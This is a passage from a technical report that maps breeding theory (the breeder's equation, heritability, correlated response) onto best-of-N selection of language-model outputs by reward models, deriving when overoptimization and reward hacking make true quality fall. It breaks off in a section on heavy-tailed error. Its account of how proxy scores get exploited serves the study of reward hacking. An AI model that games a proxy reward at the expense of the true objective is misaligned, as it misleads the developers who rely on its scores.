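# What breeding theory predicts about overoptimization when model outputs are repeatedly selected by a proxy score

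## What do breeders and best-of-N sampling have in common?

Selection on a proxy means choosing candidates by something easy to measure in the hope of getting more of something hard to measure. Animal and plant breeders do this, and for most of a century they have had a quantitative theory of how much they can expect to gain. Developers of language models do it too when they generate many outputs and use an automatic score to choose which to keep. They find that the kept outputs are not as good as their scores suggest. The arithmetic is largely the same in both fields, though they share few terms.

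A poultry breeder who wants a flock that lays well counts each hen's eggs over a season, keeps the hens with the highest counts and hatches the next flock from them. A high count comes partly from the hen's genes and partly from conditions her chicks don't inherit, such as a good spot in the henhouse or a season without illness. The daughters of the best hens will therefore lay more eggs on average than the old flock did, but fewer than their mothers.

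A chatbot might generate 16 answers to the same question and show the user the one that a reward model rates highest. A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The top-rated answer is usually better than a typical answer among the 16, but usually by less than its score implies, because it ranked first partly due to error in the score.

### Terms for selecting model outputs

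The *proxy score* is the measurable score a system uses to select outputs, such as a reward model's rating or accuracy on a small test set. The *true objective* is what we actually want from an output. An OpenAI post on the mathematics of this kind of selection gives the example "How helpful is this response?", which people can answer only by checking carefully. Experiments need a stand-in for the true objective, either a held-out test or a "gold" reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large gold reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, so they could measure both the proxy score and the gold score of any output.

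*Best-of-N* sampling, which some papers call rejection sampling or reranking, draws N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It is crude but can compete with training. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

Selection can be extended in two ways. In *multistage rejection*, candidates pass through several filters in a row. For example, GEPA, a program that improves the instructions given to a language model, first scores each new instruction on a handful of examples and runs a full validation only on those that pass. In *repeated rounds*, the outputs that survive one selection shape the candidates for the next, because developers train the model on them or the model edits them into new versions.

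Researchers often measure how much selection a system has applied by the *KL divergence*, which is how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the model's original distribution. If someone kept drawing until an output landed in the top sixteenth of what the model would produce, the distribution would move by log 16, or 2.77 nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). Best-of-16 moves it less, because the best of 16 draws does not always land in the top sixteenth. The exact value for best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N, or 1.84 nats for N = 16. Because this value grows roughly with the logarithm of N, large amounts of selection require many draws. By OpenAI's count, ten nats takes about 60,000.

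*Overoptimization* is the regime in which more selection on the proxy score, such as a larger N, lowers the true objective. This is a stronger condition than disappointment. If best-of-64 answers fall short of their scores but are still better than best-of-16 answers, that is disappointment but not overoptimization.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with a short formula:

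R = h²S

R is the *response*, the change in the trait's mean from one generation to the next. S is the *selection differential*, the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population they were chosen from. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the trait's variance that parents pass on additively to their offspring, and it lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying S by h² gives R.

In their textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, Walsh and Lynch give the example of a population with a mean of 30 and a heritability of 0.3. The breeder picks five parents with values of 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32, whose mean is 37. The selection differential S is therefore 7, and the expected response R is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The next generation should average 32.1, keeping about two units of the parents' seven-unit advantage. The response also depends on how many offspring each parent leaves, which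 will matter for repeated rounds. If the best parent leaves one offspring and the two weakest leave five each, the breeder has to weight each parent by its number of offspring when calculating S. S then drops to 4.70 and R to 1.41.

The formula follows from a regression. Write an animal's measured value as z = g + e, where g is its *breeding value*, the part it transmits, and e is everything else. If only z is known, the best guess is that g exceeds its average by h² = Var(g)/Var(z) times the amount by which z exceeds its own. The chosen parents exceed the average z by a mean of S, so their expected mean excess in g is h²S. Offspring on average receive the mean breeding value of their parents, so their expected gain is also h²S.

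This argument requires a linear relation between parents and offspring. If the relation is curved, two groups of parents with the same mean can have offspring with different means, so S alone no longer predicts the outcome. Selection also changes gene frequencies, and with them the heritability, h². As Walsh (2016) notes in a set of lectures, the equation therefore strictly holds for only one generation, though in practice it works for several.

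Cocks lay no eggs, so a breeder selecting for egg production can measure only the hens. If the breeder picks cocks at random, the response is half what it would be if both sexes could be measured and selected equally strictly. The usual remedy is to use the brothers of the best hens. This selects cocks on an indirect score, which breeders were doing long before reward models existed. A brother's genes only partly resemble his sister's, so with equally strict selection of cocks and hens, the response rises to three quarters of what measuring both sexes would give.

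### Intensity, heritability and genetic correlation

It is hard to tell from a selection differential of seven eggs how strict the breeder was, because the differential also depends on how much the hens differ. Dividing the differential, S, by the standard deviation of the trait gives the *selection intensity*, i. For a normally distributed trait, i depends only on the fraction kept. *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth*, a study of a forage crop, uses intensities of 2.06, 1.76 and 1.4 for keeping the best 5, 10 and 20 per cent of plant families.

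For best-of-N, the intensity is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16. Best-of-16 therefore selects about as hard as a breeder who keeps the top tenth, although it keeps only one output in sixteen. A breeder who kept the top sixteenth of a very large population would reach about 1.97. Best-of-16 falls short of this because it must keep exactly one output from every batch, even when a batch contains several excellent outputs or none.

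Heritability varies considerably between traits. In red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken, *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl* reports 0.17 for fear of humans and 0.47 for weight at hatching. Heritability describes a population in a particular environment, so it can change even if the genes stay the same. If a farmer gives every bird the same feed and housing, the environmental part of the variance shrinks and heritability rises.

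Breeders often want to improve a trait other than the one they measure, so they need to know the *genetic correlation*, the correlation between the heritable parts of two traits. It can differ from the observed correlation. Well-fed animals may be both more muscular and more fertile than badly fed ones even if no gene affects both traits, and then selecting for muscle does nothing for fertility. If the genetic correlation is not zero, selection on one trait also changes the other, which breeders call a *correlated response*. According to *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, artificial selection on one character almost always changes others. The size of the effect is harder to estimate. The junglefowl estimates include a genetic correlation of 0.95 between fear of humans and a measure from a hidden-food test, with an uncertainty of 0.53 either way.

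### Where the ideas came from

Textbooks usually credit the equation to Jay Lush, who taught animal breeding at Iowa State from 1930 to 1966, and to his 1937 book *Animal Breeding Plans*. But Walsh and Lynch find elements of it in Karl Pearson's work of 1903. In Lohmann Information's *Jay Lush*, Ollivier, a former student, recalls that the 1937 edition did not contain the equation and that Lush never used its present name. The 1945 edition does say, in words, that the population improves by only a fraction of the selection differential, and that this fraction is the additive genetic variance over the total variance, "which for brevity we may call 'heritability'". *Heritability in retrospect* (1977) describes a graduate student who easily traced the concept to R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright but struggled to find out who had coined the term.

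Lanoy Hazel, a colleague of Lush at Iowa State, extended the theory to several traits at once. In *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (1943), Hazel listed what a breeder must know to weigh traits against each other, including the heritability of each trait and the genetic correlation between each pair. The work most relevant to proxies is Douglas Falconer's *The Problem of Environment and Selection* (1952), which asked whether a breeder should select animals in the conditions where their descendants will live or in kinder conditions that show the trait more clearly. Falconer answered by treating performance in the two environments as two different, genetically correlated traits. A model's benchmark score and its usefulness to a customer can be treated in much the same way, as two different but correlated traits.

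### A dictionary

The table pairs terms from breeding with terms from best-of-N sampling. The pairing is this report's own synthesis, not a published result. The same is true of the comparisons after the table, except those attributed to a named source.

| Breeding | Selecting model outputs |
|---|---|
| Animals available as parents | The N outputs for one prompt |
| Measured trait, such as egg count | Proxy score |
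| Trait the breeder wants | True objective |
| Keeping the top fraction | Best-of-N |
| Selection differential, S | Winner's proxy score minus the mean score of the N outputs |
| Selection intensity, i | Expected maximum of N standard normal draws |
| Heritability, h² | Reliability of the proxy score |
| Genetic correlation | Correlation between what the proxy consistently rewards and the true objective |
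| Accuracy of selection | Proxy-target correlation |
| Correlated response | Gain in the true objective from selecting on the proxy |
| Several episodes of selection within a generation | Multistage rejection |
| Generations | Repeated rounds |
| Inheritance | Transmission |

KL divergence has no row because breeders do the same job with selection intensity.

The heritability row needs the most care because best-of-N has no offspring. The process stops once the chatbot shows the user the winning answer. *Reliability* takes the place of heritability. It is the share of the variance in a score that comes from lasting differences between candidates rather than measurement noise. Suppose the reliability is 0.3 and the system uses best-of-16. The winner's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, of which 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 is real and 1.24 is luck. If someone scored the same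 answer again with fresh noise, its expected lead would be 0.53. Rescoring therefore gives an estimate of how much of the lead was real, as measuring the next generation does for the hens.

The substitution is legitimate, and the Price equation shows why. This identity from evolutionary theory splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything that happens afterwards. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it, with average fitness set to one, as

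Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

where w is the relative contribution of each member of the first group to the second, z is the measured value, and Δz is the change in that value between the two groups. Frank derives R = h²S by letting Δz remove the part of each parent's value that offspring do not receive. The identity does not require the two groups to be ancestors and descendants; any mapping from one to the other will do. Let the first group be the 16 answers with their scores, and the second be the winner scored afresh. Then Δz removes the noise from the winner's score, and the same algebra gives the reliability times S.

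Breeders' term *repeatability* fits this quantity better than heritability. It means the share of variance that stays the same when they measure one animal repeatedly. This includes permanent effects that offspring don't inherit, just as a lucky turn of phrase is a real part of an answer even if the model would never produce it again. A breeder can raise accuracy by measuring each animal several times, but with a fixed number of measurements, that means measuring fewer animals. Walsh and Lynch compare 500 animals measured once with 100 measured five times, when the breeder must keep 50. Measuring fewer animals lowers the selection intensity from 1.75 to 0.79. With a repeatability of 0.2, their formula gives a two-thirds increase in accuracy, which is not enough to make up for the lower intensity, so the response is about a quarter lower. A developer who must choose between more candidates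 and a larger test set faces the same tradeoff.

What counts as noise depends on the scorer. A score from a 16-question test set is noisy because a different 16 questions would give a different score. A reward model run twice on the same text normally returns the same number, so in the narrow sense its reliability is close to 1. Its errors are consistent, such as a bias toward long answers, and belong in the genetic-correlation row. The *proxy-target correlation*, the correlation between proxy score and true objective among outputs to the same prompt, reflects both kinds of error. If the noise is independent of the true objective, the proxy-target correlation equals the correlation in the genetic-correlation row times the square root of the reliability. For example, a score with a reliability of 0.5 whose consistent part correlates at 0.8 with the true objective has a proxy-target correlation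 of 0.57.

For best-of-N, a score's reliability matters only among answers to the same prompt. Over a mixed set of questions, a reward model may appear to track quality well just because easy questions get both good answers and high scores. That doesn't help best-of-N, which only compares answers to one question. Maize breeders had the reverse problem, because differences in soil across a field hid the differences between plants. They divided the field into blocks and selected the best plants within each. Walsh and Lynch report that this brought gains of about 4 per cent a year, whereas selection across the whole field had done very poorly. Reliability also depends on the candidates. If a model writes 16 nearly identical answers, there is little real difference to find, and a noisy score becomes less reliable even though the scorer has not changed.

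*Transmission*, the last row of the table, is how much of the selected candidates' advantage carries over to the next round's candidates. One-shot selection has essentially none. Transmission appears only when developers train a model on the selected outputs, or when a model edits them into new candidates. Even then, the reliability of the score doesn't determine how much carries over, because a brilliant answer may owe its quality to something that neither training nor editing preserves. Cloning is a limiting case. A plant that reproduces by cuttings passes on its entire genotype, including combinations of genes that sexual reproduction would break up, so Walsh and Lynch replace h² with the larger *broad-sense* heritability, H², which counts all genetic variance. But selection among clones soon uses up the initial variation, and only mutation renews it.

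### Who has drawn the link

Gao and colleagues had the central formula in 2022 without the breeders' name for it. They considered a proxy reward equal to the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. When both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an output rises above its average by the fraction

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

of the proxy reward's excess over its own average. Put g for X and e for Z, and this is h². Gao and colleagues took their vocabulary from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and called the effect "regressional Goodhart". Their noise term is broader than measurement noise. It stands for anything that moves the proxy independently of the gold reward, so their fraction is the square of the proxy-target correlation, and only in this simple model do reliability and correlation collapse into one number.

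Hu and Tang (2026) used the name four years later in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, which studies systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. Their first proposition is that the best-scoring rewrite's true lead over the average rewrite is, in expectation, its measured lead times a variance ratio. They identify this as the breeder's equation, citing Lush and Falconer. The match is exact when the rewrites share no common error. They can share one because the system compares them all with the same current instruction, whose own score may be off. This error does not affect which rewrite wins, but it distorts the apparent gain over the current instruction. R in this proposition is the true advantage of one chosen rewrite within one round, not the mean of the next round's rewrites, so the proposition concerns reliability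 and does not address transmission.

Researchers were applying breeding theory to artificial systems before either paper. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (2021) applied it to simulated evolution of robot bodies, where offspring do inherit from parents, and estimated heritability as breeders do, from the slope of a regression. The term has also been used more loosely with language models. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026), on models that search for scientific equations, uses "weak heritability" to mean that a formula's success is hard to trace to its individual terms, rather than to describe a ratio of variances. The same paper also reports a result closer to what breeders study, that showing the model its selected earlier equations brought no measurable improvement over sampling afresh.

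## How much true quality does one round of best-of-N buy?

Under the simplest assumptions, the expected gain in the true objective equals the selection intensity times the correlation between the proxy score and that objective. Breeders multiply the same two quantities when they select on one trait to improve another.

### Intensity times correlation

We assume that the proxy score and the true objective are jointly normal, with correlation ρ, across all the outputs a model might give to one prompt. When both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, outputs with a given proxy score have an average true objective of ρ times that score. For example, if ρ is 0.6, outputs that score two standard deviations above average on the proxy are, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average on the true objective.

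Write κ_N for the selection intensity of best-of-N, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The winner's proxy score is then κ_N on average. Because the system looks only at proxy scores, the fact that an output won tells us nothing about its true quality beyond what its score already tells us. The straight line therefore holds for winners as it does for any other output, and the expected gains are

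proxy score: κ_N standard deviations

true objective: ρκ_N standard deviations

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on database search, credits this old statistical result to David and Galambos. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives it for language models in a simplified setting where the reward model's score is the true reward plus a part that depends on irrelevant features of the answer. If the true reward has standard deviation a and the irrelevant part has standard deviation b, best-of-N achieves a/√(a² + b²) of the gain that a perfect scorer would give. This fraction equals ρ and is the same for every N.

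These are averages, and individual winners vary a lot. David and Galambos's formula for the variance implies that with ρ = 0.3 and N = 100, the winner's true quality has a standard deviation of 0.96, hardly less than that of an unselected output. Because the winner's expected quality is only 0.75 above the mean, roughly one winner in five is worse than an average output. With ρ = 0.6, about one winner in 25 is.

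### More draws or a better proxy

The table gives κ_N for three values of N, along with the gain in the true objective for a weak and a moderately good proxy. The last two columns concern KL divergence, discussed below. The gains, the ratios and the comparisons based on them are this report's own calculations.

| N | κ_N | True gain, ρ = 0.3 | True gain, ρ = 0.6 | KL (nats) | κ_N / √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
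| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.62 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 5.91 | 1.33 |

For other values of N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which is within 0.005 of the exact value in all three rows. A better-known approximation, √(2 ln N), is much too high at practical values of N. Hu and Tang point out that it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for N = 4. Even at N = 1,000, it gives 3.72 instead of 3.24.

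Each tenfold increase in N adds less to the gain than the one before. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the gain by 63 per cent, from 100 to 1,000 by 29 per cent, and from 1,000 to 10,000 by 19 per cent. The gain is proportional to ρ, so raising ρ does not have diminishing returns. A developer using best-of-100 with ρ = 0.3 could get the same benefit from raising ρ to 0.39 as from making ten times as many draws.

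A large improvement in the proxy is hard to match by drawing more samples. A system with ρ = 0.3 needs about 570 draws to match best-of-10 with ρ = 0.6, and more than two million to match best-of-100 with ρ = 0.6.

The formula also lets a developer extrapolate from a small experiment. The gain from best-of-1,000 should be 3.24/1.03 ≈ 3.15 times the gain from best-of-4, because ρ cancels in the ratio. If best-of-4 improves the true objective by 0.2 standard deviations, best-of-1,000 should improve it by 0.63. A smaller improvement would mean that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

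### Which correlation?

The formula's ρ is the correlation within one prompt, and replacing it with a correlation measured across a mixed set of prompts can cause a large error. Suppose half the variance in both the proxy score and the true objective is between prompts, and the two correlate at 0.9 between prompts but only 0.3 within them. The overall correlation is then 0.6. A developer who puts 0.6 into the formula will expect best-of-100 to improve the true objective by 1.50 standard deviations, measured across all prompts. The actual gain is 0.53 standard deviations, partly because the relevant correlation is 0.3 and partly because answers to one prompt vary less than answers to all prompts.

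Embryo selection raises the same problem. Some companies let parents choose among their embryos by a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* explains that part of such a score's accuracy in the general population may come from correlations between genes and environment. Those correlations may not take the same form among siblings, and the parents are choosing among prospective siblings.

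### A nearly straight line in √KL

Researchers usually plot the results of best-of-N against KL divergence or its square root instead of N. The formula log N − (N−1)/N from the previous section is easy to derive. Let u be the share of the model's possible outputs that the winner outscores. For a single random output, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is Nu^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density over winners:

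KL = log N + (N−1) × average of log u

The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula. Nothing in this argument requires scores to be normally distributed.

The formula does require that outputs do not tie. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that it is exact when scores are continuous and no two outputs share a score, and that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions. The true value can be well below the bound if a few outputs carry much of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs an example with 200 possible outputs, where the best has a probability of one in 100,000, the second best one in 1,000 and the third best one in ten. Once the third best has been found, extra draws mostly repeat earlier outputs, and the KL divergence stalls until N is large enough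 to find the second best.

The last column of the table shows that κ_N is about 1.3 times the square root of the KL divergence. The ratio rises from 1.28 at N = 2 to 1.35 at N = 60,000. The baseline therefore predicts that the proxy score and the true objective, both measured in standard deviations, each follow a nearly straight line through the origin when plotted against √KL. The slope is about 1.3 for the proxy score and about 1.3ρ for the true objective, and both lines bend very slightly upward.

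No method could do much better at the same KL divergence. Mroueh shows that if the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average score cannot rise by more than σ√(2KL), whether the method is best-of-N or reinforcement learning. For a normal score, σ is the standard deviation, and best-of-N achieves 92 to 94 per cent of this maximum for N between 10 and 1,000. Heavier tails would raise the limit.

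Because the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, doubling the gain takes about four times the KL divergence. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 less than doubles the KL divergence, and under the baseline it increases the gain by less than a third.

### The breeder's version

Breeders who select on trait x to improve trait y predict the correlated response as

CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_Py

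Here i is the selection intensity, h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, r_A is the genetic correlation, and σ_Py is the standard deviation of y as measured. The formula comes from the same straight-line argument. The slope of the breeding value for y on the measured value of x is r_A · h_x · h_y · σ_Py/σ_Px, where σ_Px is the standard deviation of x as measured. The selected parents' mean x is i · σ_Px above the population mean, and multiplying this by the slope gives CR.

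The gain from selection depends on the choice of x, the trait selected on, as a study of Brazilian beef cattle shows. In *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, De Carvalho, Lázaro and colleagues (2025) predicted the gain in weight at 450 days of age for a selection intensity of 1. Selecting directly on that weight should add 9.8 kg in a generation, which is the standard deviation of 24.6 kg times the heritability of 0.40. Selecting equally hard on other traits, such as weight at younger ages, fat thickness and how long cows stay productive in the herd, should add between 0.1 and 9.3 kg.

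To apply the formula to best-of-N, replace i with κ_N and h_x with the square root of the proxy's reliability. In place of r_A put r, the correlation between what the proxy consistently rewards and the true objective. The remaining product, h_y · σ_Py, is the standard deviation of the breeding value for y, and its counterpart is simply the standard deviation of the true objective. The gain is then

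κ_N × √reliability × r

standard deviations of the true objective. This matches the baseline, with ρ = r × √reliability. The translation is this report's own.

### Two ways for a proxy to be wrong

Splitting ρ into r and reliability matters because the two need different remedies. In the previous section's example, the score has a reliability of 0.5 and an r of 0.8, so ρ is 0.57. If the system scores each output m times with independent noise and averages the results, the reliability rises from 0.5 to m × 0.5/(1 + (m−1) × 0.5). Four measurements raise it to 0.8 and ρ to 0.72. As m grows, ρ approaches r, which is 0.8, but never exceeds it.

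If a reward model has a reliability of 1 but its scores correlate at only 0.57 with the true objective, it gives the same expected gain as the noisy score for a given N. But averaging four runs of this model changes nothing, because every run makes the same errors. Only a scorer that rewards something closer to the true objective can raise ρ.

Averaging several reward models is a partial remedy because it cancels the errors peculiar to each model but keeps the ones they share. Models trained on similar data are likely to share some errors. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and others that such ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward-model errors.

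For scores from a test set, the noise depends on the number of questions. Hu and Tang compared the current instruction with rewritten ones and measured a noise variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per test question. Dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives a standard deviation in the measured gain of 4 to 11 percentage points with 16 questions, and 1 to 3 points with 256. A 16-question test therefore usually can't distinguish a true improvement of two points from noise.

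More measurement costs money that could pay for more candidates. In the previous section, measuring 100 animals five times each did worse than measuring 500 once, because the breeder had to keep 50 animals either way. Best-of-N keeps only one output, so repeated measurement can do better. With the noisy score above, a developer who can afford 400 scorings could score 400 outputs once each, for an expected gain of 1.68 standard deviations. Scoring 100 outputs four times each gives 1.79 and requires only a quarter as many outputs. Between N = 100 and N = 400, κ_N grows so slowly that the lost candidates matter less than the improvement in reliability.

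The split also shows when selecting on a proxy works better than measuring the true objective. Suppose one human rating of helpfulness has a reliability of 0.3. Selecting on single ratings gives a ρ of √0.3, or 0.55, even though the raters are judging the right thing. A noiseless reward model with an r of 0.7 does better with the same N, even though what it measures differs slightly from helpfulness.

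Pig breeders face a similar choice. Pigs in groups bite each other's tails and ears, and because watching for bites takes too much labour, breeders score the damage instead. In *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*, Hegedűs, Leite and colleagues (2025) predicted how much tail damage would fall per generation if breeders selected the best 5 per cent. Selecting on tail damage itself would reduce it by 0.54 genetic standard deviations, while selecting on the sum of tail and ear damage, a less relevant trait, would reduce it by 0.61.

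The summed score has a higher accuracy than direct selection on tail damage (0.36 against 0.28), but its genetic correlation with tail damage is only 0.80. Multiplying its accuracy by that correlation gives 0.29, which is hardly better than direct selection. Most of the summed score's advantage comes from selection intensity. Keeping the best 5 per cent of a normal distribution gives an intensity of 2.06, but the breeding values in this study were not normal, and the realized intensity was 2.14 for the summed score and 1.90 for tail damage.

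Hegedűs and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no trait is especially limiting. If nine pigs in ten have no damage, the breeder cannot tell those nine apart. Best-of-N has the same problem with coarse scores. If nine outputs in ten pass a test, the score has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The winner can score at most 1, so the intensity cannot exceed 0.33, no matter how many outputs the model generates. The values of κ_N in the table are for a score fine enough to separate the best outputs.

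### Measuring ρ when the gold labels are noisy

A developer usually estimates ρ by comparing proxy scores with human ratings or test results, which have noise of their own. Breeders split the correlation between two measured traits into a genetic and an environmental part. Crain, Haghighattalab and colleagues (2021), in *Development of whole‐genome prediction models to increase the rate of genetic gain*, a study of a perennial grain crop, write it as

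r_P = h_x · h_y · r_A + e_x · e_y · r_E

where r_P is the observed correlation and r_E is the correlation between the environmental parts. In this standard formula, e is √(1 − h²) for each trait.

For model outputs, r_E is the correlation between the errors in the proxy score and the errors in the gold labels. Suppose the proxy score and the gold labels each have a reliability of 0.5, and r is 0.6. Then ρ, which determines the gain, is 0.6 × √0.5, or 0.42. If the errors are independent, the developer will observe a correlation of 0.30 between the proxy score and the gold labels and underestimate the gain. If the errors correlate at 0.4, perhaps because both scores come from the same test questions, the observed correlation will be 0.50 and the developer will overestimate the gain.

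Crain and colleagues avoid bias from shared errors by correlating predictions from one year's data with the plants' performance in the next, assuming the two years' environments are unrelated. A developer can similarly remove this bias by estimating ρ with fresh questions and different raters. Dividing that correlation by the square root of the gold labels' reliability then corrects the underestimate caused by noise in the labels.

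### Truth plus noise

The model of Gao and colleagues, in which the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent normal noise Z, leads to the same baseline. Written out in full, the expected gold reward of outputs whose proxy reward is c is

E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The average of the first bracket over the best-of-N winners is the selection differential S. The fraction corresponds to h² (see the previous section), so the gold reward rises by R = h²S.

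The proof finds the slope of the straight line that predicts X from X + Z, which is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because the noise Z is independent of X, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance is Var(X) + Var(Z). Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for noise that isn't normal, provided that the noise is bounded and small and the gold reward is normal.

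This equation has ρ² where the baseline has ρ, but the two agree. The proxy and gold rewards are in the same units here, and noise raises the proxy's standard deviation to that of the gold reward divided by ρ. Best-of-N therefore raises the proxy by κ_N/ρ gold standard deviations, and multiplying by ρ² gives ρκ_N, as in the baseline.

Z includes more than measurement noise, so we can divide it into a consistent bias B and measurement noise M. The reliability is then the share of the total variance due to X and B together, and r² is the share of that combined variance due to X alone. Their product is Var(X) over the total variance, which is ρ², as the split of ρ requires. Gao and colleagues' fraction measures how much selection is wasted, but we can't tell from it whether repeated measurement could recover any of that loss.

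### Why the baseline forbids decline

If ρ is positive and stays constant, the expected gain in the gold reward rises with N, because κ_N does. The gap between the proxy score and the gold reward also grows. For example, if the proxy is the gold reward plus noise and ρ = 0.6, best-of-10 raises the proxy by 2.56 gold standard deviations and the gold reward by 0.92, a gap of 1.64. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 5.40 and 1.94, a gap of 3.46. In both cases, the gold reward rises 36 per cent as much as the proxy.

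The baseline predicts disappointment, as defined in the previous section, at every N above one, but never overoptimization. A gap that widens as N grows doesn't by itself show that a developer has selected too hard, since it widens even while each extra draw still improves the average output. A falling ratio of true gain to proxy gain is better evidence of trouble, because the ratio stays constant under the baseline.

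A negative ρ would make the true objective fall from the second draw onwards. This would not be the familiar kind of overoptimization either, in which the true objective rises before it falls, because the curve can't change direction while ρ is constant.

The result does not depend on normal distributions. An extra draw either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with an output that has a higher proxy score. If the average true objective rises with proxy score over the whole range that selection reaches, the replacement cannot lower the true objective on average. A curved rise instead of a straight one would change the size of the gain, but the gain would still never fall with more draws.

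This holds for averages over many prompts and many sets of draws, but results for individual prompts can be quite different. Gao and colleagues give the example of the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Under the baseline, such reversals are due to chance and should cancel out over many questions.

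Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score rose with more selection and then fell. They concluded that the kind of noise their equation assumes could not be the proxy's only flaw.

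## What makes the true objective fall as N grows?

The Gaussian baseline assumes that outputs with higher proxy scores are better on average, however high the scores go. Extra draws may therefore improve the true objective less than the proxy score suggests, but they don't lower it on average. The true objective can fall as N grows only if this assumption fails near the top of the score range. Where it fails determines how large N can get before more draws lower the true objective.

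### An exact criterion

Let u be an output's proxy quantile, the share of the model's possible outputs that it outscores. Let m(u) be the average true quality of outputs at quantile u. The winner's quantile has density Nu^(N−1), so its expected true quality is

V(N) = ∫ m(u) Nu^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this means best-of-N depends on proxy scores only through their ranks, so taking the logarithm of every score would not change which output wins. The integral also shows that only a small part of the score range matters when N is large. At N = 64, half of all winners come from roughly the top 1 per cent of outputs.

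N is a whole number in practice, but the integral makes sense for values in between, so we can differentiate it. The derivative of Nu^(N−1) with respect to N is the same density multiplied by (1/N + log u). Hence

V′(N) = average of m(U) × (1/N + log U)

where U is the quantile of a winner. The average of log U over winners is −1/N, as the KL formula required, so the bracket is log U minus its own average. Multiplying m(U) by that deviation and averaging gives a covariance:

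V′(N) = Cov(m(U), log U)

The covariance is taken over the outputs that would win at the current N, so outputs that almost never win have almost no influence on it. Increasing N raises the true objective if higher-scoring winners do better on it than lower-scoring winners, and lowers it if they do worse. Adding one draw changes the expected true objective by exactly (N+1)/N × Cov(m(U), U).

This covariance form is this report's own derivation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) expresses an equivalent condition for the turning point as an integral equal to zero.

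Robertson's covariance theorem states that selection changes the mean of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Here the group before selection is the winners at N, and the group after selection is the winners at N + 1. An output at quantile u of the proxy score has relative fitness (N+1)u/N, which is the ratio of its chance of winning with N + 1 draws to its chance with N. The theorem is the Price equation without its second term, which is zero here because winning does not change an output's quality.

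Writers on Goodhart's law distinguish a *regressional* effect from an *extremal* one. The regressional effect is the shortfall that the baseline already predicts. The extremal effect occurs when the proxy relates to the true objective differently at extreme scores than at ordinary ones. If the error is normal and independent of true quality, the regressional effect alone cannot make m(u) fall.

### A relation that bends

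Suppose a reward model favours detailed answers, and detail improves an answer until it becomes bloated. Let s be the proxy score in standard deviations from its average, and let the average true quality at score s be

0.6s − 0.15(s² − 1)

This rises until s = 2 and falls afterwards. Best-of-N then has an expected true quality of 0.67 standard deviations at N = 10, 0.71 at N = 30, 0.68 at N = 100 and 0.50 at N = 1,000. It peaks just above N = 30, where a typical winner scores about 2. (The numbers in this example are this report's own, as are those in the rare-exploit example below.)

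The proxy-target correlation in this example is exactly 0.6, because for a normally distributed score the curved part of the formula is uncorrelated with s. A developer who knew only the correlation would expect a gain of 1.94 at N = 1,000, almost four times the true figure. The breeder's equation is inaccurate for the same reason when the relation between parents and offspring is curved.

A gentle bend does limited damage. In this example the winner is still better than an average output until N reaches tens of thousands.

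### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the true objective can also fall when the error is independent of it, if very large errors are common enough. They write the proxy score as V + X, where V is the true objective and X is the error, and keep only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold t. Best-of-N acts much like a threshold that rises with N.

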